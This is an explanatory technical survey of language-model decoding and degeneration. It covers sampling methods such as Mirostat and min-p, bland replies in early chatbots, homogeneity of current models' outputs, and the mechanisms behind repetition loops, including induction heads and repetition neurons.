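In the 2022 paper that proposed typical sampling, Meister and colleagues had people rate stories by a version of GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Typical sampling scored 4.15 at its best setting, top-p 4.13 and the human stories 4.12. With a standard error of 0.02, these scores are practically tied. Typical sampling also repeated itself at least as much as top-p at p = 0.95. Its practical advantage was that its repetition stayed near the human level over most of its settings, whereas top-k and top-p needed more careful tuning. For news summaries, beam search got the highest rating, as its success in translation would suggest.

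*Mirostat* adjusts itself as it goes. The user chooses a target surprisal, and the software repeats four steps for each token:

1. It estimates how quickly the probabilities fall from the most probable token downwards, assuming that they follow Zipf's law.
2. It uses that estimate and a running limit on surprisal to choose a value of k.
3. It samples a token from the top k.
4. It compares the token's surprisal with the target. If the token was too surprising, it lowers the limit for the next step, and if the token was too predictable, it raises it.

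### Loops at one setting and nonsense at another

Basu and colleagues designed Mirostat to avoid two opposite failures, repetition (the "boredom trap") and incoherence (the "confusion trap"). They gave the smallest GPT-2 a passage about Claude Shannon's wartime meeting with Alan Turing and continued it with top-p sampling. With p = 0.4, the model soon began repeating that Turing had taken his algorithm from "the Kriegsmarine's famous E-2". With p = 1, which is plain sampling, it produced nonsense about police in Birmingham who found someone "not guilty of breach of OKF law". The average surprisal was 1.5 bits per token in the loop, 6.3 in the nonsense and 5.3 in the passage's real continuation.

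When Basu and colleagues generated 900-token texts, small values of k or p made the average surprisal fall as the text went on, and repetition grew. Large values made surprisal rise, and the text became less coherent. Moderate values kept surprisal steady, as in human text, but they had to find those values by trial and error.

The Mirostat paper found that, for a given GPT-2 model, the amount of repetition depended mainly on the average surprisal and hardly at all on whether top-k, top-p or Mirostat had produced the text. Repetition of whole sentences nearly disappeared above about 2.5 bits per token. Mirostat can also repeat itself if its target surprisal is too low. With a target of 1.8 bits, it wrote three times in two paragraphs that "the project was to be conducted by" some group of cryptographers.

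In a test with 43 raters, text at 3 bits per token scored highest for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half of the raters thought a person had written it. Ratings for top-p and Mirostat were similar at the same surprisal. The test used a single prompt, so the 3-bit figure may not apply more widely. It also seems to conflict with the advice from Holtzman and colleagues to match the perplexity of human text, since 3 bits is well below the human level in the Shannon example. Raters may prefer GPT-2 to be a little more predictable than a person because many of its surprising words are mistakes.

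### Why removing unlikely tokens works

The usual explanation for truncation is that a model gives too much probability to tokens that make no sense in the context. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that truncation can exclude all such tokens if the model never underestimates a token's probability by too much. Suppose the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that could come next add up to one, so the model must give those tokens at least 0.95 in total. That leaves at most 0.05 for all the tokens that could never come next, so any token given more than 0.05 must be possible.

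More generally, if the model underestimates the logarithm of a token's probability by at most δ, a cut-off of

$$\tau = 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

removes every impossible token. It usually removes some good tokens as well.

The proof explains why a cut-off can help, but it doesn't justify the settings people use. If the model sometimes gave a token half of its true probability, the guaranteed cut-off would be 0.5, which is far stricter than any common setting. At the start of a story, where hundreds of words are possible, that cut-off would remove every token. Finlayson and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what a word's "true" probability is, and suggest using the process that produced the internet's text as a stand-in.

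Finlayson and colleagues also identify one reason models can't get all the probabilities right. A model calculates its logits from a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. With a few thousand numbers, it can't produce every possible distribution over tens of thousands of tokens, so raising the logit of one token may unavoidably raise the logit of an unsuitable one. This limit is called the *softmax bottleneck*. They built a sampler that uses the weights of the model's last layer to work out which tokens the limit may have affected. It can drop a token and keep a less probable one, which a simple cut-off never does. In pilot tests it beat ordinary cut-offs when both were sampling from few tokens.

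Truncation does not prevent loops, because a loop is made of tokens that are too probable and a cut-off leaves those in place. Greedy decoding, the most extreme form of truncation, rarely picks an implausible token but loops the most. Truncation can even make a loop permanent by removing every token except the one that continues it.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as a way to generate creative text at high temperatures without losing coherence. One of their examples is a sentence defining a rainbow, where the next word should be "light". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, and thousands of poor tokens gain probability. Top-p still allows "water" and "moisture" at this temperature, while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

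The main tests used Mistral 7B, an open model, on two sets of questions. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
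| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p is clearly more robust than top-p at high temperatures. But the large gaps on GPQA mostly show that the model could still give a valid answer with min-p, since the questions have four options and random guessing would score 25%. On GSM8K, both methods did best at the lowest temperature, where top-p was slightly ahead.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute the broader claim that min-p gives better and more varied text. They found that the first version of the min-p paper left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain sampling. Using the full data, they compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. The raters'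 written comments showed that more of them preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

They also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, with models from four families, 31 temperatures and six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. For fairness, they compared each method's best scores from equal numbers of randomly chosen settings. Min-p performed about as well as the others. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p performed better than the others on 2 of 12 models.

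Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each method at its best, which is the right test of whether min-p can produce something the others can't. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature, which matters to someone who has already chosen a high one. Each GSM8K problem also has a single right answer, so scores on it are weak evidence about creative writing.

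The order of truncation and temperature scaling also matters. In the first human study, the software truncated first, so top-p selected tokens before the temperature had flattened the distribution. In the rainbow example, top-p with p = 0.9 would keep only "light" at any temperature if applied in this order. The study therefore did little to test min-p's main advantage. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with the temperature applied first, and min-p led in some high-temperature conditions. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, min-p scored lower in those conditions than at milder settings. The evidence supports min-p as protection against a temperature that is too high, but doesn't show that it produces better text than well-tuned top-p.

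### Recommended settings

The recommended settings for these methods are mostly moderate. Holtzman and colleagues describe p between 0.9 and 1 as the normal range for top-p, and Basu and colleagues suggest a target of about 3 bits for Mirostat with GPT-2. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a ratio between 0.05 and 0.1 for min-p. They also advise against combining min-p with other truncation methods, because people have tuned the usual settings for each method on its own.

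The same settings can give different results in different software. According to Chen and Wang, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates by default before it applies the temperature, while the Transformers library applies the temperature first. The order makes no difference at temperature 1, but at temperature 2, top-p with p = 0.9 may give readable text in llama.cpp and nonsense in Transformers.

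## Dull replies in dialogue systems before large language models

Always choosing the most probable text led the chatbots of about 2015 to 2019 to answer many messages with "I don't know". These were *sequence-to-sequence* models, in which a neural network read the message one token at a time, condensed it into a list of numbers, and wrote a reply from those numbers. The design came from translation, and Vinyals and Le (2015) applied it to conversation in *A Neural Conversational Model*. They trained a model on 62 million lines of film subtitles, treating each line as the reply to the one before.

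Vinyals and Le's model got some simple questions right, such as how many legs a cat has. When the researchers asked about the purpose of emotions, it wrote "i don't know", and it gave much the same response to a series of questions about morality. The researchers warned that people are not trying to predict the next line when they talk.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) measured the problem in a similar model. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, but four stock replies made up 32% of the model's output. Two of them contained "I don't know", and the other two were "I don't think that is a good idea" and "Oh my god".

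### Why the bland reply wins

Suppose 90% of replies to "How old are you?" give an age, spread evenly over 60 ages, and 4% are "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1.5%, so the most probable single reply is "I don't know", even though nearly everyone knows their age. Different wordings of the same age would divide the probability further. Bland replies vary less, so their probability is divided among fewer alternatives, and the same bland reply fits almost any message.

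As with the biased coin, the most probable outcome is atypical. Sampling from these invented probabilities would produce "I don't know" only 4% of the time, but early chatbots mostly used greedy decoding or beam search.

Divided probability can't fully explain dull replies. In the model Li and colleagues tested, the top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", and "I'm fine" also ranked above every age they list. "I'm fine" is common in conversation but makes no sense here, so the model's replies also depended too little on the message.

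Training data rarely contains many replies to exactly the same message. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, about 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages have only one reply, according to *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019). The competition between replies must therefore come largely from similar messages, which a network treats in similar ways. The paper proposes removing from the training data the messages that have the most varied replies and the replies that follow the most varied messages.

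Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested the explanation by making translation more like conversation. They trained an English-to-German translator on 5.8 million sentence pairs, then retrained it after randomly re-pairing a share of the sentences. In the entropy column below, a lower number means that the translator used fewer different words in its output.

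| Share of pairs shuffled | BLEU | Length compared with human translations | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.2 | 98.9% | 9.98 |
| 50% | 21.1 | 96.6% | 9.66 |
| 75% | 17.2 | 92.6% | 9.39 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 74.0% | 4.46 |

The output became shorter and plainer, as the explanation predicts, but the change was modest until the shuffling was complete and the English sentence carried no information about the German one. Random sentences are also a crude substitute for the many sensible replies to a real message. The experiment shows that loosening the link between input and output can produce dullness, but not how much of a chatbot's dullness comes from this.

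### Penalizing replies that fit everything

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply T to a message S by a different score:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)\right\}$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which is all that remains when λ = 0. The second term lowers the score of replies that are common whatever the message. With λ = 1, the score is the *pointwise mutual information* between message and reply, which measures how much more probable the reply becomes once the message is known.

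The table applies this to three replies to "How old are you?", using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Reply | Probability given the message | Probability overall | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 0.04 | 0.005 | −3.2 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| Twenty-five. | 0.015 | 0.0001 | −4.2 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Twenty of five old. | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | −13.8 | −2.3 | 9.2 |

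With a moderate penalty, the reply that gives the age scores highest, but with the full penalty the garbled reply does, because rare strings gain the most from the second term. Li and colleagues did find that their model tended to choose ungrammatical replies. To counter this, they penalized only the first few words, which most influence the rest of the sentence, and added a term for the reply's length.

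Their other version avoids p(T) altogether. By Bayes' theorem, the score above ranks replies in the same order as

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

The last term measures how easily one could guess the message from the reply. "Twenty-five" gives a strong clue and "I don't know" gives almost none. Computing the term requires a finished reply and a second model trained to predict messages from replies, so the software first used beam search to list candidates, then re-ranked them. If the list contained only bland replies, re-ranking could not help much. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), a review of the problem, includes the extra training and the need for a varied list among the method's drawbacks.

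On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and distinct-2, the share of bigrams that are distinct, from 0.11 to 0.27. On film dialogue, the version that penalizes common replies worked better, raising distinct-2 from 0.014 to 0.066. In reply to "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary model generated "I don't know" and the new one "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

Human judges preferred the re-ranked Twitter replies over those from ordinary beam search by a small margin, 0.11 on average. The researchers had told the judges to favour specific replies, so even this margin somewhat overstates the improvement. An older translation-based system scored even higher on distinct-2, at 0.35, but the judges liked its replies less. Specific replies can also be wrong, such as "Long," one of the new candidates for "How old are you?"

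### Two bots talking to each other

A more specific reply doesn't guarantee a better conversation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a mutual-information model talk to each other. In one conversation, a bot said it was going to the restroom, the other replied "See you later", and both repeated that line for the rest of the printed exchange. In another, one bot wrote "I don't know what you are talking about", the other replied that the first didn't know what it was saying, and they kept repeating these two lines.

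Each of these lines is a passable reply to the line before it. The models received only the previous two turns as input. If the decoding method always makes the same choice from the same input, a repeated pair of turns leads to the same continuation, and the conversation cycles until something outside interrupts it.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent this with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, or reward. The reward for each turn had three parts:

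- A quarter of the weight went to turns that were unlikely to draw one of eight listed dull replies.
- Another quarter went to turns that differed in meaning from the same bot's previous turn.
- The remaining half went to turns that fitted the conversation, measured by mutual information.

The researchers then started conversations from 1,000 test messages. They counted a conversation as over when a bot gave a dull reply or when two consecutive turns by the same bot shared more than 80% of their words. Conversations lasted an average of 2.68 turns with the ordinary model, 3.40 with the mutual-information model and 4.48 with the reinforcement-learning model. This measure favours the reinforcement-learning model because its reward penalized nearly the same things that ended a conversation.

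The human ratings are better evidence, and they show most of the improvement only when judges rated whole conversations. For single replies, judges preferred the reinforcement-learning model 40% of the time and the mutual-information model 36% of the time. For five-turn conversations, they preferred the reinforcement-learning model 72% of the time and the mutual-information model 12% of the time.

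Some loops remained, but they were longer. In one conversation, a bot gave its name as Daniel, the other asked how old it was, and the first answered, "Twelve. What's your name?" The second bot also said it was called Daniel and was twelve, and the same three lines repeated with the roles reversed. The reward compared only consecutive turns by the same bot, which always differ in a three-line cycle.

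### Controlling repetition and blandness separately

Blandness and repetition are different faults. If a bot says "I don't know" once to each of a thousand users, its replies are bland, but no single conversation contains any repetition. A bot can also be repetitive without being bland, for example by telling one user the same unusual story five times. Distinct-n is computed over all the replies together, so both faults lower the score and it can't be used to distinguish them.

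In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues adjusted the two separately. They trained a chatbot on conversations between strangers who had each received a short invented personality. More than 100 people then rated each of 28 versions of the chatbot after chatting with it for six turns.

Their main method, *weighted decoding*, changes each candidate word's score during beam search:

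$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{context}) + \sum_i w_i f_i(w)$$

Here each f is a feature of the word, and each wᵢ is that feature's weight. To reduce repetition, See and colleagues gave a negative weight to words that would complete a bigram the bot had already used. They distinguished repetition within a turn, of the bot's own earlier turns, and of the other speaker. Repetition of the bot's own earlier turns was by far the worst in the original model.

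Reducing repetition improved every quality that people rated, and all but one, how human the bot seemed, came close to human scores. The best setting repeated fewer bigrams than people do. Reducing repetition also discouraged questions, which reuse phrases such as "do you" and "what is". A version meant to ask a question in every turn did so only 80% of the time until See and colleagues relaxed the rule against repetition.

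One study controlled blandness by giving rare words extra weight in a chatbot's replies. When the user mentioned studying law, the unadjusted bot wrote "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it also asked "How long have you been studying?" At 7, it wrote that it had "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a string of words from several languages. People found the bot most engaging at a weight of 4, where its words were about as rare as those in human conversations. Compared with a version that only controlled repetition, this one seemed more interesting but was less fluent and made less sense.

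### How alike current models' answers are

Current chatbots often give similar answers to open-ended questions, though they rarely answer an ordinary question with "I don't know what you are talking about". For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 real user requests 50 times. They compared the answers by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

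These models sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In the invented example about ages, sampling would have restored variety because the model still gave specific replies plenty of probability. Here, much of the narrowness is in the probabilities themselves. Even at temperature 2 with min-p, 61% of the similarity scores stayed above 0.8.

The answers seem more or less narrow depending on what they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a subject and vocabulary. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8.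 The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, those comparing time to a river and those comparing it to a weaver. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% used the river and 14% used the weaver, and some answers gave several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the shares were 90% and 3%. The correction makes the answers look more concentrated on one metaphor, though a few used rarer ones. But people have also compared time to a river since ancient times, and without human answers to the same request, it is hard to tell whether the models are unusual.

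*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares the similarity of model and human answers in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.86 for repeated answers from one model, 0.75 between models and 0.66 between people. Models resembled one another more than people did in every language except Basque. The human sample was small, with about three writers per request, and a shared house style may explain part of the gap. But people hired online may use chatbots to write their answers, which would inflate the similarity between people. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small human sample of their own because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

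Studies of longer writing have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by models were more alike than stories by people, especially when they came from the same model. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models imitated groups of different writers. Every imitation was less varied than every human group, including people who had used AI to find ideas.

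The closest modern equivalent of the stock reply may be a stock structure. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) divided replies to people in distress into moves such as paraphrasing the problem and validating the person's feelings. One short template of moves matched 88% to 92% of the replies from three models and 61% of those from people. Unlike "I don't know", the models' replies are popular with readers, and someone who sees only one has little reason to find it dull.

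Language models lose some of the variety in their output when developers turn them from base models into assistants. According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote less varied stories than their base versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the loss in Olmo 3 models to the mix of training data and concludes that changes made during generation can't fully repair it.

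Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on 12 subjects and tried five bolder wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were too unclear to classify.

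## Why each repetition makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how much each copy of a sentence raises the probability of another. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to a model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With the sentence "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Because the researchers supplied the copies instead of letting the model generate them, any rise had to come from the repetition and not from the model's original preference for that sentence.

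Xu and colleagues tested a transformer with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, one earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the *self-reinforcement effect*, and they trained a model to reduce it with a method called DITTO.

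Repetition made even random strings of tokens more probable. One string began "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine", and the probability of "rounds" climbed as the copies accumulated. The tokens in ordinary sentences started with higher probabilities, which rose faster and levelled off at a high value after only a few copies. Arithmetic may explain part of this difference. If an earlier copy adds 3 to the logit of the loop's next token, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.95, but a probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.02. Greedy decoding chooses probable tokens, so it tends to produce the sentences that repetition reinforces fastest.

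Chen and Wang extended these measurements to 200 copies and to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report the *log-odds* of the loop's next token, which for a token with probability q is

$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In every model, the median log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies. Most curves then kept rising slowly, but after 60 to 110 copies three dipped slightly. After 200 copies, the median ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B.

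When the log-odds of continuing the loop are 6, the chance of leaving it at a given token is about 1 in 400. If every token in a 20-token sentence were at that level, plain sampling would write about 20 more copies on average before leaving the loop. At log-odds of 18, it would write more than three million on average.

However, a loop is most likely to break at its least certain token, which a median does not show. In half of the sentences, every token eventually had a probability of at least 0.9, but this took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. At that point, some samplers leave the loop's token as the only candidate, which is called a lock.

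### How a network copies

Xu and colleagues doubt that the model is imitating repeated sentences, because only 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeat the one before. They suggest that it has learned to copy from earlier text. Names and set phrases recur throughout a long article, so after "I love oranges" has appeared once, a model can often improve its predictions by making "oranges" more likely the next time "I love" appears.

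Transformers have a known mechanism for this. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Induction heads are ordinary attention heads that acquire this behaviour in training, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They need help from an earlier layer, because the token to copy initially carries no information about the token before it. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the process for the text "a b c a b", where the next token should be "c":

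1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer looks from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current position. The position of "c" now also carries the information "preceded by b".
2. At the final "b", an induction head in a later layer searches the context for a position marked "preceded by b" and finds "c".
3. The induction head copies "c" towards the output, which raises its logit.

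None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean, which fits the finding that random strings reinforce themselves too. Researchers can therefore use random tokens to find induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* feeds a model 128 random tokens twice in a row and measures how much of a head's attention goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 positions would score about 0.008, and the paper counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3.

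Much of the evidence that induction heads matter comes from small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which disabling them harmed *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The heads also appear abruptly in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated, and many heads contribute to it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

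Induction heads suggest a simple reason why extra copies help: each one gives the head another place to find the same answer. Suppose the context has 100 unrelated tokens followed by n copies of a 20-token sentence. An imaginary head gives a weight of 55 to each position that matches and 1 to every other position. Ignoring the unfinished copy, the share of its attention that goes to the right token is

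$$\frac{55n}{55n + 19n + 100}$$

This is 32% with one copy, 59% with five and 70% with twenty, and it never exceeds 74%. Like the measured curves, it rises quickly and then levels off.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the context contained only copies, so the proportion of matching positions changed little after the first copy. The probabilities kept rising anyway, so other parts of the network probably add to the effect.

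### Neurons and features that respond to repetition

Each layer of a transformer also has a *feed-forward network*, which processes one position at a time after the attention heads have gathered information from elsewhere. It consists of thousands of units called *neurons*, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four base models, three English and one Japanese. For each neuron n, they averaged the activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after, then took the difference:

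$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$$

The models had about 170,000 to 330,000 neurons each, and only a small number showed a large difference. In Gemma-2B, the four neurons with the largest differences also became more active as the loop went on, so they are good candidates for explaining the missing part of the rise.

A neuron could respond to a loop without helping to cause it, so Hiraoka and Inui also set the most responsive neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began, using 100 new looping texts per model. This removed the repetition from up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings, while zeroing random neurons had less effect. They conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, but that figure is hard to interpret as a share of the cause because other neurons may take over when some are off.

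When the researchers switched the neurons on by adding 1 to their activations partway through texts that had not looped, many of the texts began to loop. Boosting random neurons also caused many loops, so disturbing the network must explain some of the effect. But in one text about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. These neurons therefore seem to promote copying from earlier text, not just any repetitive output.

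The last layer has more repetition neurons than any other, and the middle layers have a second cluster. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect a repeated pattern and those in the last layer reproduce it. They found that repetition neurons and induction heads only loosely match in where they occur. In Gemma-2B, some layers had many of both, but in Pythia and Llama their distributions across layers did not match well.

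Neurons are hard to study partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To avoid this problem, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used *sparse autoencoders* in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a pool of thousands, ideally with one meaning each. Yao and colleagues boosted the features one at a time, had the model answer questions, and counted a feature as a repetition feature if the answers had a repetition score of at least 0.4. The table shows the average scores on questions that ask for lists.

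| Model and layer | Unchanged | Random features boosted | Repetition features boosted | Repetition features reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The high scores from boosting these features are partly circular, since Yao and colleagues had selected them for that effect. The results of reducing the features, in the last column, are better evidence. The score fell on list questions but changed little on ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove. The score also counts repeated single words, so a drop could reflect a wider vocabulary rather than fewer loops.

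The features found most consistently related to names, times and mathematics. "Repetition feature" therefore describes what boosting the feature does, not necessarily what the feature represents.

### Natural loops and induced loops

The reinforcement curves come from copies that researchers inserted, and a loop that a model starts by itself may work differently. Mahaut and Franzon compared the two kinds of loop using 16,000 truncated sentences, 82% of which led Pythia-1.4B into a cycle under greedy decoding. For each loop, they built two prompts. The natural prompt was the original opening plus anything the model wrote before the cycle began. The induced prompt was only the repeated text, given twice. Both prompts made the model write the same loop, so the researchers could compare how the network produced identical output in each case.

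In natural loops, the tokens had high probability and low entropy from the first cycle. In induced loops, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply, and entropy dropped sharply after the second cycle. The model's confidence later became similar in both kinds of loop.

Mahaut and Franzon compared attention heads by training a mapping from each head's output to the vocabulary and checking whether the head favoured the loop's next token over the strongest competing token. In natural loops, most heads favoured the loop token to some degree, and none strongly favoured the competing token. In induced loops, a few heads strongly favoured the loop token, most were close to neutral, and some favoured the competing token, more strongly with each cycle. One head in layer 8 favoured the loop token in natural loops but the competing token in induced ones, while a head in layer 10 was active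 only in induced loops.

Two other heads, in layers 4 and 9, contributed to both kinds of loop. In natural loops they became strongly active only at the second cycle, once the context contained two copies to match. This suggests that something other than copying produces the first repetition in a natural loop, and that copying contributes afterwards. If so, the reinforcement curves describe how a loop continues but provide little evidence about how it starts.

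The two kinds also responded differently to top-p sampling. When the prompt contained several copies, induced loops usually kept the same text, even at high values of p. Natural prompts still led to repetition, but often of different text. Given the line about a Justice League download, the model wrote a sentence about the first DC Comics film with a strong female lead when sampling with p = 0.6. Given the Mortal Kombat line it had looped on, the model wrote that line again, even with p = 1.

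Mahaut and Franzon read the heads' outputs without disabling any heads, so they can't show that a particular head is necessary. Part of the difference in confidence also comes from how they built the prompts. They chose natural prompts that had already led to a loop under greedy decoding, whereas the induced prompts left out the opening that had made the text likely. The smallest model they tested, Pythia-70M, relied on much the same two heads for both kinds of loop, so the separation may not exist in every model.

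### The cost of switching off copying

If induction heads and repetition neurons sustain loops, an obvious remedy is to disable them. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested what else this would impair. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label a new one. In one task, strings like "XHXH" were labelled "Foo" and random strings like "ZEWF" were labelled "Bar".

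They then disabled 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers, 250 in the late layers, or the 31 strongest induction heads (3% of all heads). The table shows how many percentage points each intervention raised or lowered the model's accuracy in labelling patterned examples.

| Pattern | Middle neurons off | Late neurons off | Induction heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (XHXH) | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
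| Repeated letter (VDDD) | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| A fruit, then an animal | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

The heads and late neurons that help sustain loops are thus also important for learning from examples. Disabling the late neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 40%, but it also lowered scores on a translation test by as much as 12 BLEU points, a large loss. Disabling the middle neurons also reduced repetition, and it changed translation scores by less than one point. Doan and colleagues recommend this as the better compromise.

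Disabling the induction heads and late neurons together lowered the share of correct labels by more than 90 percentage points on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues take this as evidence of a cascade, in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. The result would also fit two routes that work in parallel. In a cascade, completely disabling either the heads or the neurons should do as much damage as disabling both. The researchers disabled only some of each, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

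Turning off the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced looping, but turning off more brought some of it back, and turning off random heads also reduced looping somewhat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, that runaway repetition comes from heads, neurons and features working together rather than from a single faulty part.

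### Can one neuron stop a loop?

A more hopeful possibility is that a few neurons matter for loops in particular. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such neurons in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. These models often loop when asked for long factual lists. When listing the 88 constellations, for example, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 entries right and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest.

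In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from a set of 128 outputs, but the researchers had chosen the neuron using the same prompts and random seeds. On 96 outputs from new prompts and seeds, the edit fixed five loops and caused three new ones, reducing the total only from 6 to 4, a change well within chance. It also reduced the number of outputs that ended naturally from 90 to 81.

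Larger edits did better. The table shows how the final edit to each model performed on new prompts and seeds, compared with five random edits of the same size and type. The 26B model divides most of its feed-forward computation among many small networks called *experts*, so its edits disabled experts instead of neurons.

| Model | Parts edited | Loops in 96 outputs, before | Loops in 96 outputs, after | Fewer loops than with every random edit? |
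|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | Only with reasoning on |

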